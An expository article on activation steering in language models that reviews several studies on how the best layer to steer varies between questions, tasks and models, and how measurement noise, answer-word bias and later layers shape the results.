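To score the effect, the paper subtracts the logit of the opposite answer from the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour, at seven steering strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5. Steerability is the slope of the line that best fits these differences. For example, if the difference is −1 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

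Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several of their 40 datasets, the vector shifted the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions. The form of the answer explained part of the variation. Steering tended to work better when the answer that matched the behaviour was "Yes" than when it was "No", even though the examples used to build the vector were balanced between the two.

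One study steered every question at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which has 40, because the best layer hardly changed from one dataset to another. But these layers were the best on average, and a different layer might have worked better for any single question.

### The best layer for each question

In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) looked for that layer in the same two models. They measured the steerability of each question at every layer, using 1,000 questions for each of 13 of the behaviours. Their fixed layer for each behaviour was the one that worked best on average. Using the best layer for each question raised steerability over the fixed layer by an average of 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen. A question's best layer was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

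They also constructed a tiny model to prove that the best layer can depend on the input. It has four possible input tokens, and its state is a pair of numbers (a, b). Layer 1 looks up the pair for the token, and layer 2 replaces negative numbers with zero. With their chosen weights, the score for the behaviour simplifies to

u = 2a − g(b) − 1

where a and b are the values after layer 2. The penalty g rises from 0 to 3 as b goes from 0 to 4, and stays at 3 until b reaches 12. It then falls steadily, reaching 0 at b = 16 and −3 at b = 20. Contrastive activation addition gives the vector (1, −6) at layer 1 and (1, 4) at layer 2.

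| Token | State after layer 1 | Score without steering | Steered at layer 1 | Steered at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t2 | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t3 | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| t4 | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

For t1 and t3, b is already negative and layer 2 sets it to zero, so lowering it further at layer 1 makes no difference. Raising it from 0 to 4 after layer 2 triggers the full penalty. For t2 and t4, lowering b from 16 to 10 triggers the penalty, while raising it to 20 adds a bonus. Steering at the wrong layer always gives a lower score than not steering.

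But all four tokens go through the same operations at the same layers. The best layer to steer differs between them only because the same push has different effects on different starting values. The best layer can therefore vary with the input even when each computation stays at the same layer.

### Predicting the layer in advance

Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network for each behaviour to predict the best layer for a given prompt, which avoids trying every layer. An embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, which the network takes as input. They trained each network on 40 per cent of the questions and tested it on 50 per cent.

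The experiments used contrastive activation addition and Learn to Steer, which computes a new vector for each prompt. The table includes a later check on Qwen3-32B, a newer 64-layer model.

| Model | Steering vector | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Same for every prompt | 1.259 | 1.502 | 19% |
| | New for each prompt | 2.098 | 2.363 | 13% |
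| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Same for every prompt | 1.493 | 1.675 | 12% |
| | New for each prompt | 1.888 | 2.071 | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same for every prompt | 0.229 | 0.985 | 330% |
| | New for each prompt | 0.873 | 0.982 | 12% |

With contrastive activation addition, steering at the predicted layer raised the share of questions on which the model's response moved in the intended direction, from 75 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 83 to 85 per cent in Qwen-1.5.

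Steering at the predicted layer still worked better than steering at the fixed one when the researchers added a sentence encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, such as "You subscribe to the moral philosophy of deontology," to the system or user message. This held in all four settings without retraining, and the improvement was 12 to 47 per cent for contrastive activation addition. In a few cases, steering at the fixed layer moved the model in the wrong direction on average, while steering at the predicted layer moved it in the right one.

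Two further tests used longer answers and compared the total log-probability of a good answer with that of a bad one. On safety questions, steering at the predicted layer instead of the fixed one raised steerability from −0.045 to 0.857 in Llama and from 5.044 to 5.982 in Qwen-1.5. But still only 56 per cent of the safety questions in Llama moved in the intended direction, up from 48 per cent. The fixed layer did better only on truthfulness in Qwen-1.5 with a new vector for each prompt, and the difference was within the margin of error.

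The choice of vector often matters more than the choice of layer. In Llama and Qwen-1.5, using a new vector for each prompt at a fixed layer worked better than using the same vector for every prompt at a predicted layer. In Qwen3-32B, contrastive activation addition at a fixed layer worked on only 52 per cent of questions. Adapting the vector gave most of the improvement that adapting the layer did. So when steering fails on a question, a better vector at the same layer may help as much as a different layer.

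### How noise exaggerates the best layer

Steering at the predicted layer gives gains of 19 and 12 per cent, much smaller than the 55 and 86 per cent from steering at the best layer chosen in hindsight. Part of the gap arises because the predictor is only moderately accurate. The larger gains are also inflated because they are based on the highest of many noisy scores, a problem that also affects results from probes and back-patching.

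Suppose a question has a true steerability of 1.0 at each of 32 layers, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 1.5. Choosing the layer with the highest score would then appear to improve steering by about 50 per cent, even though every layer works equally well.

Errors can also make the best layer appear to change from question to question. In Llama, the best layer is 3.8 layers from the fixed one on average. If it were equally likely to be any of the 32 layers, the average would be eight or nine, so some layers must work better than others. But they could be the same layers for every question. If the 15 layers centred on the fixed one always worked equally well and chance decided which came out best, the average would be 3.7.

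Gadgil and colleagues' data suggest that small differences often decide which layer is best for a question. On average, steering at a question's second- or third-best layer still worked better than steering at the fixed layer. They also retrained the predictor, using as each question's target whichever of its top three layers was most often the best for other questions. This raised steerability further, to 1.538 in Llama and 1.745 in Qwen-1.5, even though many of the new targets were not the best layer for their question. Knowing the exact best layer therefore seems to help little beyond knowing its general region.

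Running the same prompt again would not expose this kind of error. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026), a repeat run changed only 3.0 per cent of the chosen layers. The more important errors come from details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question, the order of the options and the examples used to build the vector. The vector can also add noise, especially for behaviours that are hard to steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for these behaviours need more examples before their direction stabilises.

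A useful repeated measurement would reword each question, swap its options and build new vectors from other examples. Researchers would choose the best layer from one set of measurements and score it on another. In a simple model where all layers are equally good on average, the share of the hindsight gain that survives is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance of the layers' true effects on a question, and σ² is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, half of the gain remains. If the best layer changes as much between two wordings of the same question as between two different questions, its variation is weak evidence of any difference between the questions.

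The predicted layer avoids this problem because the network selects it before anyone measures the result. Its gains are therefore good evidence that no single layer is the best one to steer for every question, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour itself happens at different layers.

### Layers that favour "Yes"

Nelwan and Wicaksono tested a simpler explanation for such gains. They steered three layers at a time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, testing six behaviours from the same collection. They focused on questions where the unsteered model gave the matching answer a probability below 99 per cent.

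In Llama, steering at the best fixed set of three layers, chosen on training questions, raised the probability of the matching answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Using a network to rank the layers separately for each question raised it by 26.3 points. In Aya, the gains were 13.4 and 13.8 points.

They then replaced the ranking with two fixed sets, one for questions whose matching answer is "Yes" and one for "No". A classifier that predicted the answer from the prompt was wrong in 3.4 per cent of cases. Separate rankings did better than the two sets in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and none of 12 on Aya. However, finding the two sets took far more trial runs than training the ranking network. When the researchers limited both methods to the same number of runs, the two sets still did better in every comparison on Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 on Llama.

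The likely reason is that some layers' vectors favour a particular word. On Llama, steering at one fixed set of layers raised the probability of the matching answer by 10 to 19 points when that answer was "Yes", but lowered it when the answer was "No". Across both models, steering at five layers chosen this way turned 249 right answers wrong and corrected only 228. Gadgil and colleagues' predictor also reads the full prompt, so it may have learned some of the same pattern.

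The best layers may depend on more than the answer word. In all twelve settings where Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this, a question's own best layers worked better than those of another question with the same answer. This comparison favours a question's own layers, because the search chose them for their effect on that exact prompt. The advantage might disappear if the question were reworded.

For many questions, steering failed whichever layers were chosen. The unsteered models strongly preferred the opposite answer on 206 test questions, and on 155 of these no method changed that answer, even a search through all 4,960 sets of three layers. These failures must have a cause other than the choice of layers, at least with these vectors at the strengths the researchers used.

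### A push that fades

A vector can also change the state at one layer without changing the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening each one was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's states while it was still reading. The researchers then used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

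In one study, researchers added the vector for happiness at layer 8 only. Probes at that layer detected the change, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. When the researchers steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair by later layers, but steering at eight layers may also have worked because the combined change was larger.

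Vectors built from average differences in activations, as in contrastive activation addition, worked at a single layer. So an intervention at one layer can fail because its direction is wrong, even when the layer is suitable. A probe's weights give a direction that helps predict a rating, but later layers may use a different direction to produce the rating.

### Best layers by task and model

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) compared the best layers for steering across four tasks and three models. It divided the space of possible vectors into "sharp" directions, where a small change can have a large and erratic effect on the output, and "flat" ones, where the effect is smaller but more consistent. The table gives the layer at which the flat part of each steering vector led to the smallest share of inputs being scored as steered the wrong way, with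 that share in brackets.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0%) | 16 (50%) | 15 (47%) |
| Correcting misconceptions | 14 (50%) | 14 (25%) | 19 (59%) |
| Respectful replies | 10 (36%) | 20 (63%) | 21 (66%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (71%) | 10 (31%) | 8 (25%) |

Azizi and colleagues conclude that different behaviours become easy to separate from surface features at different depths. But they tested only three layers for each task and model, and not always the same three. In Mistral-7B, they tested layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusals and layers 19, 20 and 21 for misconceptions, so the best layers for these two tasks were bound to be at least seven apart. They also compared tasks rather than inputs within a task. Even at the best of the three layers, steering went the wrong way on at least half of the inputs in six of the twelve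 cases.

Correcting a steering vector could improve its effect at the same layer. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary vector meant to strengthen refusals lowered the refusal rate from 78 to 44 per cent. Removing the vector's sharp part raised the rate to 98 per cent. The sharp part makes up at most about 5 per cent of a vector's squared length.

### Where the behaviour happens or where the push survives

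The argument for using steering to locate a concept is that steering should work best at the layer where the model handles that concept. Tan and colleagues expected the best layer to match the concept's level of abstraction. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that positive sentiment might depend on ideas about acting in a film review and ideas about flavour in a restaurant review, and that these ideas could appear at different layers.

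But the effect of a push also depends on everything that happens after it. For a small push of strength α at layer l, the change in the output logits on input x is approximately

change in logits ≈ α · J_l(x) · v_l

Azizi and colleagues base their analysis on the matrix J_l(x), which describes how a small change after layer l affects the logits through the remaining layers. This matrix varies from input to input. The remaining layers can amplify or cancel a change made by steering. Steering at a later layer leaves fewer layers that can do this, but it may come too late to influence the relevant operation.

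The best layer to steer can differ between inputs even when the computation being steered always happens at the same layer. In a hypothetical 16-layer model, layer 10 determines how conscientious the answer sounds for every question. On a short question, a steering vector added after layer 5 reaches layer 10 intact and works well. On a longer question, layer 7 overwrites the vector's direction, so steering has to happen after layer 7, 8 or 9.

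The best layer for steering a concept may not be where the model represents it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that process text, sound and images, and found that the best steering layer often differed from the layer where probes read emotion best. The best steering layer was between 48 and 74 per cent of the way through each model, while the best probing layer ranged from 29 to 100 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes worked best at the last layer, where no later layer can use the added vector, and steering there had almost no effect.

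Wang and colleagues describe steering in the better region as about 26 times as effective, but they steered four layers together there and only one layer in the comparison. Steering layer 18 alone was about seven times as effective as steering the last layer, and its effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

*TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) also found that how easily a layer could be read was a poor guide to where to steer. Steering at the layer where examples of the two answers were easiest to tell apart did worse than steering at a random layer in three of five models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it did worse than not steering at all. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. In MDLM, probing worked best at layer 8 and steering at layers 5 to 7, but in SEDD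 the best layers for probing and steering were not separated.

Steering can also work well at several layers for the same input. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that the vectors from the most effective middle layers pointed in similar directions, so one layer could often substitute for another. Choosing the three layers with the largest individual effects gave nearly the same improvement as searching every set of three, although the two methods often chose different layers. The best layer to steer therefore seems to be one of several where intervening changes the output, and it need not be the layer that performs the computation.

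The last layer at which a push still works would be better evidence of where the model makes its decision than the layer at which a push works best. If the imaginary model made its decision at layer 10 on one question and at layer 14 on another, a push after layer 12 could affect only the decision at layer 14. Researchers would have to make sure that the vector wasn't raising the probability of "Yes" directly. They could subtract the vector just before the output matrix, so that only its effect on the later layers remained.
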